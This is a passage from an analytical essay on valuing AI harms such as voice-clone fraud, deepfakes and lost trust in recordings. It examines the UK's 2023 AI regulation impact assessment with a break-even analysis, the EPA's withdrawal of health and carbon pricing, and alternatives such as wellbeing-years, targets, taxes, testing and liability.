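Zhang and Zhang propose measuring the decline outside a simulation by comparing how many users leave a platform after high and low exposure to pollution. This could mislead, because about a third fewer of the German newspaper's readers left after a quiz that lowered their trust. The quiz warned readers about fakes, which differs from exposing them to fakes, and they subscribed to a newspaper rather than using a social media platform. Still, people who trust the alternatives even less have a reason to stay.

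### Asking people who doubt the question

Trust is also hard to value with a survey because the survey works only if respondents believe what the researchers tell them. In the Exxon Valdez survey, someone who suspected that the photographs were fake, or that the tax would pay for something else, would have voted against the plan however much they cared about the coast.

Suppose households are surveyed on what they would pay to keep recordings reliable. Each would pay $50 a year if it believed the plan would work, and nothing otherwise. If 80% believe it would work, the average answer is $40. If fakes later reduce that share to 50%, the average falls to $25. People want reliable recordings as much as before and have fewer of them, which should raise the price, but the surveyed price falls. Excluding the doubters raises the average to $50, but it leaves out the people who have lost the most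 trust.

Other respondents trust too much. The grandmother's neighbour still believes every familiar voice, so he would pay nothing to solve a problem he does not know about. The interviewer has to explain voice cloning to him first, and the Canadian experiment suggests that this explanation may also make him doubt genuine calls.

For now, this difficulty seems less serious than the missing unit and the missing link from fakes to trust. Surveys have always faced disbelief, and good ones already check for it. In the social media experiment, students thought the mass deactivation of Instagram had only about a 45% chance of going ahead, yet their answers were still clear enough to change the sign of the result. Those who thought it more likely were keener to have everyone quit, so disbelief led the researchers to understate the harm. The German readers' trust in their newspaper was also barely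 lower after the AI quiz than after the other one, averaging about 2.89 rather than 2.91 on a scale with a maximum of 3.

The difficulty would be much worse in a country where people already judge recordings by which side they support. A survey there might produce the lowest price for trust because so little of it is left.

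## What happens to harms left without a price

Governments have to decide how to regulate AI whether or not anyone has priced trust or autonomy. If a harm has no price, officials have to weigh it in some other way or it will not affect the decision. British officials faced this problem in 2023, when they compared several possible AI laws and had no monetary value for most of the harm each would prevent.

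### The strictest law and its £7.5 billion loss

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) compares three options with doing nothing. Under the first, existing regulators would follow principles voluntarily. Under the second, they would have a legal duty to consider the principles, with help from a central team. The third would create a new AI regulator and copy the European Union's draft AI Act, including its ban on systems that use subliminal techniques to distort people's behaviour in harmful ways.

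| Option | Net value over ten years | Reduction in harm | Harmless uses lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary principles | −£168 million | Low | Low |
| Legal duty on regulators | −£351 million | Medium | Low |
| New regulator and bans | −£7,510 million | High | High |

Doing nothing ranks first on the monetary figures alone, with a net value of zero. Officials still recommended the second option because they thought it best balanced growth, public trust and Britain's standing in AI.

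Compliance accounts for £6,664 million of the third option's costs, and most of that would fall on ordinary businesses that develop AI for their own use. Officials assumed that 40% of all businesses using AI would have to act. They marked this figure red in their table of assumptions, with the comment "No evidence to support this estimate", but still used it to calculate the total.

There is no figure for the harm prevented. The department's consultants, Frontier Economics, had advised in *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023) that nobody could yet quantify it. They listed social manipulation, including deepfakes and highly targeted messages, among the three main harms to consider, but could not estimate how many harmful outcomes a law would prevent, because AI causes harm in too many ways and some are hard to observe. The estimate therefore fails at the third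 step, from exposure to effect, before anyone has to put a value on the harm.

When a law bans a product, counting the costs but leaving out the harm means that lost profit counts against the ban even if it came from harming users. Officials expected the third option to close about 110 companies with average revenue of £3.4 million and a 10% profit margin, and they counted the lost profit, about £37 million a year, as a cost. If one of those companies makes £1 million a year in profit by tricking its users, closing it adds £1 million a year to the cost of the law, but the money its users keep isn't counted as a benefit.

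Trust does appear in the total, but only as extra profit for AI companies. For either of the two milder options, the department calculated the gain from higher sales as

0.05 × 40% × 0.12 × £11,232 million × 10% = £2.7 million a year

Experts estimated that the law would raise trust by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Officials counted only 40% of that, because two of the five kinds of risk that affect buyers seemed relevant to AI regulation. They used a factor of 0.12, from a study of online shopping, to convert lower perceived risk into greater willingness to buy. The calculation also uses the AI industry's revenue and profit margin. For the strictest option, experts expected trust to rise by 0.08 points, which gives £4.2 million.

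Under the formula, an advertising campaign that made people trust AI more without making it safer would produce the same benefit. The formula also leaves out trust in anything other than AI products, so it would assign no benefit to a law that made familiar voices reliable again.

Officials calculated one figure for harm prevented, in a case study on discrimination at work. They took an estimate that such discrimination costs Britain £127 billion, assumed that AI causes 1% of it and that regulation would prevent 10% of that share, and arrived at roughly £100 million (the exact product is £127 million). They left this figure out of the total. The original study was no longer online, so they could not tell what period the £127 billion covered, and the 1% and 10% were only illustrations. These are good reasons to distrust the figure, but the 40% of businesses figure had little better support.

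### The break-even sum officials left out

The department used break-even analysis for the Online Safety Act, and could have used it here. At the Treasury's 3.5% discount rate, ten equal payments at the start of each year are worth 8.61 times one payment. Dividing the net loss by that number gives the yearly benefit the strictest option would need:

£7,510 million / 8.61 = £872 million a year

That is £16 for each of about 54 million adults, in 2019 prices. The calculation assumes that the benefits start at once and stay the same each year. If the law had no effect for the first two years, the later benefits would have to be worth £1,131 million a year, or £21 per adult. The £16 must also be what remains after subtracting the third option's unpriced costs, including the harmless uses of AI it would prevent.

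The department tested how its costs would change under other assumptions, so a range is easy to calculate.

| Assumption about costs | Net loss over ten years | Break-even benefit a year | Per adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer businesses have to act | £4,354 million | £506 million | £9 |
| Main estimate | £7,510 million | £872 million | £16 |
| More businesses have to act | £10,537 million | £1,224 million | £23 |
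| A third of systems count as high-risk | £21,861 million | £2,540 million | £47 |

The third option is worth choosing over the second only if it prevents at least £832 million more harm a year than the second does. By recommending the second, officials acted as if the extra protection were worth less than that. But they never calculated the figure, so their choice should not be read as a considered valuation.

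Break-even analysis needs a good estimate of costs and someone who can judge whether the threshold is plausible. That judgement is easy when the threshold is tiny or absurdly large, but £16 a year is neither. It sounds modest for protection from manipulation, unfair decisions and fakes. In total, though, it comes to £872 million, which equals the cost of about 540,000 frauds at the department's figure of £1,611 each, or a third of the online frauds it counts in a year. A minister could easily reach opposite decisions depending on which way the sum was described.

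If the £127 billion estimate for discrimination is a yearly cost and the law prevents a tenth of the discrimination that AI causes, the law breaks even on discrimination alone once AI causes about 7% of the total. Researchers could investigate whether 7% is realistic, but they couldn't do the same with a rating of "High".

The method can also be abused. Suppose officials justify five rules by saying that each needs only £16 worth of trust per adult. Together the rules need £80 per adult, and people may not value the combined improvement that highly. Officials should add up the thresholds of all the rules that rely on the same unpriced benefit.

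### Pricing the costs but not the lives

British officials had no price for most AI harms, whereas the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped using a well-established method for pricing deaths from air pollution. In its January 2026 economic analysis of a rule for new gas turbines, EPA (2026) announced that it would no longer put a money value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone. It said earlier analyses had given the public "a false sense of precision". It would keep estimating emissions and would resume pricing when it had enough confidence in its models.

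The agency particularly criticised using an average value for each ton of pollution, since a ton does more damage near a city than in a desert. It also argued that the health effects become more uncertain as the air gets cleaner. Both objections are more about how exposure affects health than about the value of a life.

They would justify publishing a wider range. But Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) point out in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* that EPA already published ranges. Its software calculated the uncertainty in both the number of illnesses and their value, and expert panels had repeatedly reviewed the methods. Hubbell led the team that developed the software, so he is defending his own work, but the published ranges are a matter of record.

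EPA did not apply the same caution to costs. It estimated that the turbine rule would save companies $33.8 million to $87.0 million at a 3% discount rate. According to Hubbell and Krupnick, the analysis contains six lines on cost uncertainty and never quantifies it. The range of savings reflects only how many efficient turbines companies might build.

An EPA spokeswoman told reporters that "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering or not valuing" people's health, and the agency's head, Lee Zeldin, promised to keep considering lives saved (ABC News, 2026). W. Kip Viscusi, an economist who helped develop the government's method for pricing risks to life, disagreed. He told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Newsday, that valuing expected lives saved at zero was "unprecedented" and would undermine the case for all health and safety regulation.

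EPA kept only the tons of emissions in its analysis. The spokeswoman's claim could be true of a government that also counted the deaths and weighed them without a price. Robinson explains in *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution* that emissions alone reveal almost nothing about health unless someone estimates who breathes the pollution and how it affects them. EPA's turbine analysis describes asthma and early death in words but does not estimate how many cases the rule would cause or prevent.

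EPA could have used break-even analysis without pricing any deaths. Its rule lets some efficient turbines emit more nitrogen oxides, which form both particles and ozone. On EPA's higher estimate, the turbines built in a single year would save their owners $20.8 million over 30 years, after extra building costs, and emit 94 more tons a year. If those emissions continue for 30 years, they amount to about 1,840 tons when discounted at the same 3% rate as the savings. The exemption is therefore worthwhile only if each ton does less than about $11,000 in damage. EPA counted 30 years of fuel savings but reported emissions only up to 2032, so a reader comparing its tables would miss most of the pollution.

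Break-even analysis can settle whether a larger rule is justified. Robinson cites EPA's earlier estimates that its 2024 standard on fine particles would cost about $590 million in 2032 and bring benefits of more than $22 billion. Even if EPA overstated the benefits by a factor of 37, the true benefits would still roughly match the costs, so someone who doubts that the estimate is precise can still support the standard.

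Some people doubt that the missing prices will change decisions. Jeff Holmstead, who ran EPA's air office under George W. Bush, told Axios (*The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*) that officials had mostly used such figures to win support for rules they had already chosen. Hubbell says the change does not directly affect the legality of national air quality standards but makes the consequences harder to explain to the public. Even if Holmstead is right about how officials use the figures, outsiders can challenge a published estimate.

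### The end of the official carbon price

The social cost of carbon had more critics than the air pollution estimates, and the federal government abandoned it earlier. Agencies had used such estimates since 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). On 20 January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a review and disbanded the group of agencies responsible for the figures. EPA then announced that it was revisiting the number, which its head said had been used to impose "major costs". That complaint is about the figure's effects and is not evidence that the figure was wrong.

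In May 2025 Clark (2025), the White House's acting head of regulation, told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* to stop pricing climate damage unless a statute plainly required it. He repeated the order's charges that the calculation had "a poor basis in empirical science" and no foundation in legislation. The instruction withdrew the price of $190 a tonne, as Chemnick (2025) reported in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*. Clark expected the cases where a statute required a price to be "few to none", according to the memo as quoted by Argus Media. In those cases, agencies were to do the minimum and normally count only damage within the United States.

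The memo gave uncertainty as a reason, and the estimates are uncertain. But the administration did not object to uncertain benefits in general. The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat* reports that another memo from the White House budget office encouraged agencies to emphasise benefits of deregulation that are hard to quantify.

EPA repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles in February 2026 and for power plants in September. Researchers outside government still price the damage. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in November, estimates that these repeals and a further planned one would cause 95,000 early deaths between 2032 and 2050. It values the health and climate benefits lost through the two greenhouse gas repeals at more than $3.4 trillion, over five times the savings.

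A government can therefore drop an official price even after economists have spent decades working on it. A price for manipulation or trust would be easier to dismiss, because there is much less evidence behind it and EPA's objection would apply more strongly. So governments have good reason to keep other ways of taking these harms into account.

### Wellbeing-years

One alternative is to measure harm in life satisfaction instead of money. A wellbeing-year is a change of one point in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. Analysts can compare policies by their cost per wellbeing-year, without putting a money value on the harm. They can also convert wellbeing-years into money. Since 2021 the UK Treasury has recommended a value of £13,000 per wellbeing-year in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. At £13,000, a fraud that lowers the victim's satisfaction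 by 0.03 points for a year would cost £390 on top of the stolen money, whether the victim is rich or poor.

This works for harms with identifiable victims, if researchers can survey enough of them and find similar people to compare them with. It is much less useful for a small loss spread over everyone. The strictest British option could easily be worth its cost without anyone being able to show it. To break even, it would have to produce about 67,000 wellbeing-years a year, or 0.0012 points of satisfaction per adult. If satisfaction has a standard deviation of about two points, researchers would need to survey some 20 million people before the law took effect and 20 million after to detect that change reliably.

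Satisfaction also misses some harm altogether, such as manipulation that leaves people content and secret monitoring they never discover.

### Several measures side by side

Officials can report each harm in its own unit instead of pricing it, and let a minister weigh the harms against each other. The minister does not need to weigh them if one plan costs less than another and prevents more fraud and more fake sexual images, because that plan is better whatever each harm is worth.

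A minister choosing between plans may need only to judge how bad one harm is relative to another, without putting a price on either. Suppose two plans cost the same. The first prevents 9,000 frauds and 200 fake images, and the second prevents 8,000 frauds and 300 fake images. The second is better if one fake image is worse than ten frauds.

But this doesn't help a finance ministry decide how much to spend on the two harms together. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, since ten harms make 45 pairs. British officials cautioned that their Low, Medium and High ratings for unpriced costs compare options only within one category, so a minister can't assume that a High reduction in harm balances a High loss of harmless uses. Frontier Economics had warned that readers would be tempted to look only at the numbers, and a column of labels beside a loss of £7,510 million makes that more likely.

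### Severity rankings

Ranking harms takes less information than counting or pricing them. *AI Harmonics* (2025) uses incidents that people have graded by severity, without needing to know how much worse one grade is than the next. It finds that political and physical harms are the most concentrated and should get priority. A related method from 2026 uses Lorenz zonoids, a multidimensional version of the curve economists use to show income inequality.

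Ranking harms by severity helps decide what to investigate first, but adding up the grades is risky. Suppose one type of misuse caused ten grade 2 incidents and another caused one grade 4 incident. If the grades are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, the first type scores 20 and the second 4. If they are worth 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 points, the first scores 100 and the second 1,000. Both scales put the grades in the same order, so the order alone is not enough to determine which type of misuse did more harm.

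Rankings built from incidents also depend on what people report. Incident databases will include a deepfake of a president, but they may have no entry for a million people becoming slightly less sure that the voices they hear are real. No ranking shows how much money to spend on reducing the top-ranked harm.

### Limits and targets

A legislature can also ban conduct it considers unacceptable, or set a limit that nobody may exceed. It then needs a clear definition and a way to catch offenders, but no price for the harm. This suits cases where the act itself is wrong, such as secretly exploiting a child's loneliness. But the scope of a ban is hard to set. A ban on all emotional persuasion would catch charities and anti-smoking campaigns, and a ban that applies only after proof of serious damage would miss much of the manipulation it was meant to stop. To decide how broad the ban should be,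 the legislature still has to compare the harm with the loss of useful products.

Britain has used another approach for carbon since 2009. Parliament sets an emissions target, and economists estimate the cost of the measures needed to meet it. Officials then value each tonne of carbon at the cost per tonne of the most expensive measure required, and use that value in other decisions. The value does not depend on estimates of how carbon affects harvests or species, so the American dispute over climate damage would not affect it.

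The same method could work for cloned-voice fraud. Suppose Parliament wants to prevent 60,000 cases a year. Bank call-backs can prevent 40,000 at £50 each, and verified caller identities can prevent another 30,000 at £200 each. The cheapest plan prevents 40,000 cases with call-backs and 20,000 with verified identities, for a total of £6 million. Officials would then value preventing a fraud at £200 when considering any further measure, and would reject one that cost £900 per case.

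That £200 is the cost of meeting the target and may be far below the harm to a victim. If Parliament had chosen 30,000 cases instead, the value would be £50, though each fraud would do just as much harm. The method keeps policies consistent with a political decision, but it cannot show that the decision was right. It also requires something to count. Parliament can set a target for frauds, and perhaps for fake sexual images, but epistemic trust has no agreed unit.

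### Which policies need a price

A tax designed to correct a harm depends most heavily on pricing that harm. Economists recommend setting the tax equal to the damage from one more unit of the taxed activity, so that companies and users take that damage into account. If an extra hour of cloned speech causes 30p of damage on average, the tax should be 30p. If officials can price only the fraud, at 10p, they will unknowingly set the tax 20p too low.

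*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives several reasons why the side effects of AI are hard to measure. A tax on use would also fall on harmless and harmful uses alike. An hour of cloned speech may be an audiobook or a hundred scam calls. At 30p an hour, the publisher pays for harm it does not cause, and the tax would hardly deter the scammer. A carbon tax avoids this problem because a tonne of emissions does the same damage whoever emits it. A government could still tax AI to raise revenue, but that tax would not need to match any harm.

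Testing needs less information than pricing because the regulator does not have to value the harm in pounds. It can require a developer to measure how often its chatbot uses manipulative tactics, and refuse approval if the rate is higher than that of existing products. The regulator must still choose a pass mark and be confident that the test predicts what happens outside the laboratory.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, modelled a government that does not know how harmful a new algorithm will be. They found that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing was enough to produce the best outcome. Combining testing with liability, which makes developers pay for the harm they cause, came close to that outcome when testing was cheap, even if a developer could not pay for all the damage.

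Liability lets the government act without setting a price in advance, but a court has to set one later. British courts already do this for discrimination. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology cites a scale for injured feelings that runs from £900 to £8,600 for minor, isolated incidents and from £25,700 to £42,900 for more serious ones. Judges can apply a similar scale to a woman whose classmate made a fake sexual image of her. Unlike officials drafting a law, they know what happened to her. Nobody has a large enough claim to sue over lost epistemic trust, and a victim would struggle to show which fake caused the loss.

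A government can ban a practice without pricing each violation, but it still has to decide how much to spend on enforcement. Suppose an inspector costs £80,000 a year and can remove ten manipulative apps a year. Hiring the inspector is worthwhile if each app would have done at least £8,000 of harm. Officials may not know whether an app does £50,000 or £5 million of harm, but the inspector is worth hiring in either case.
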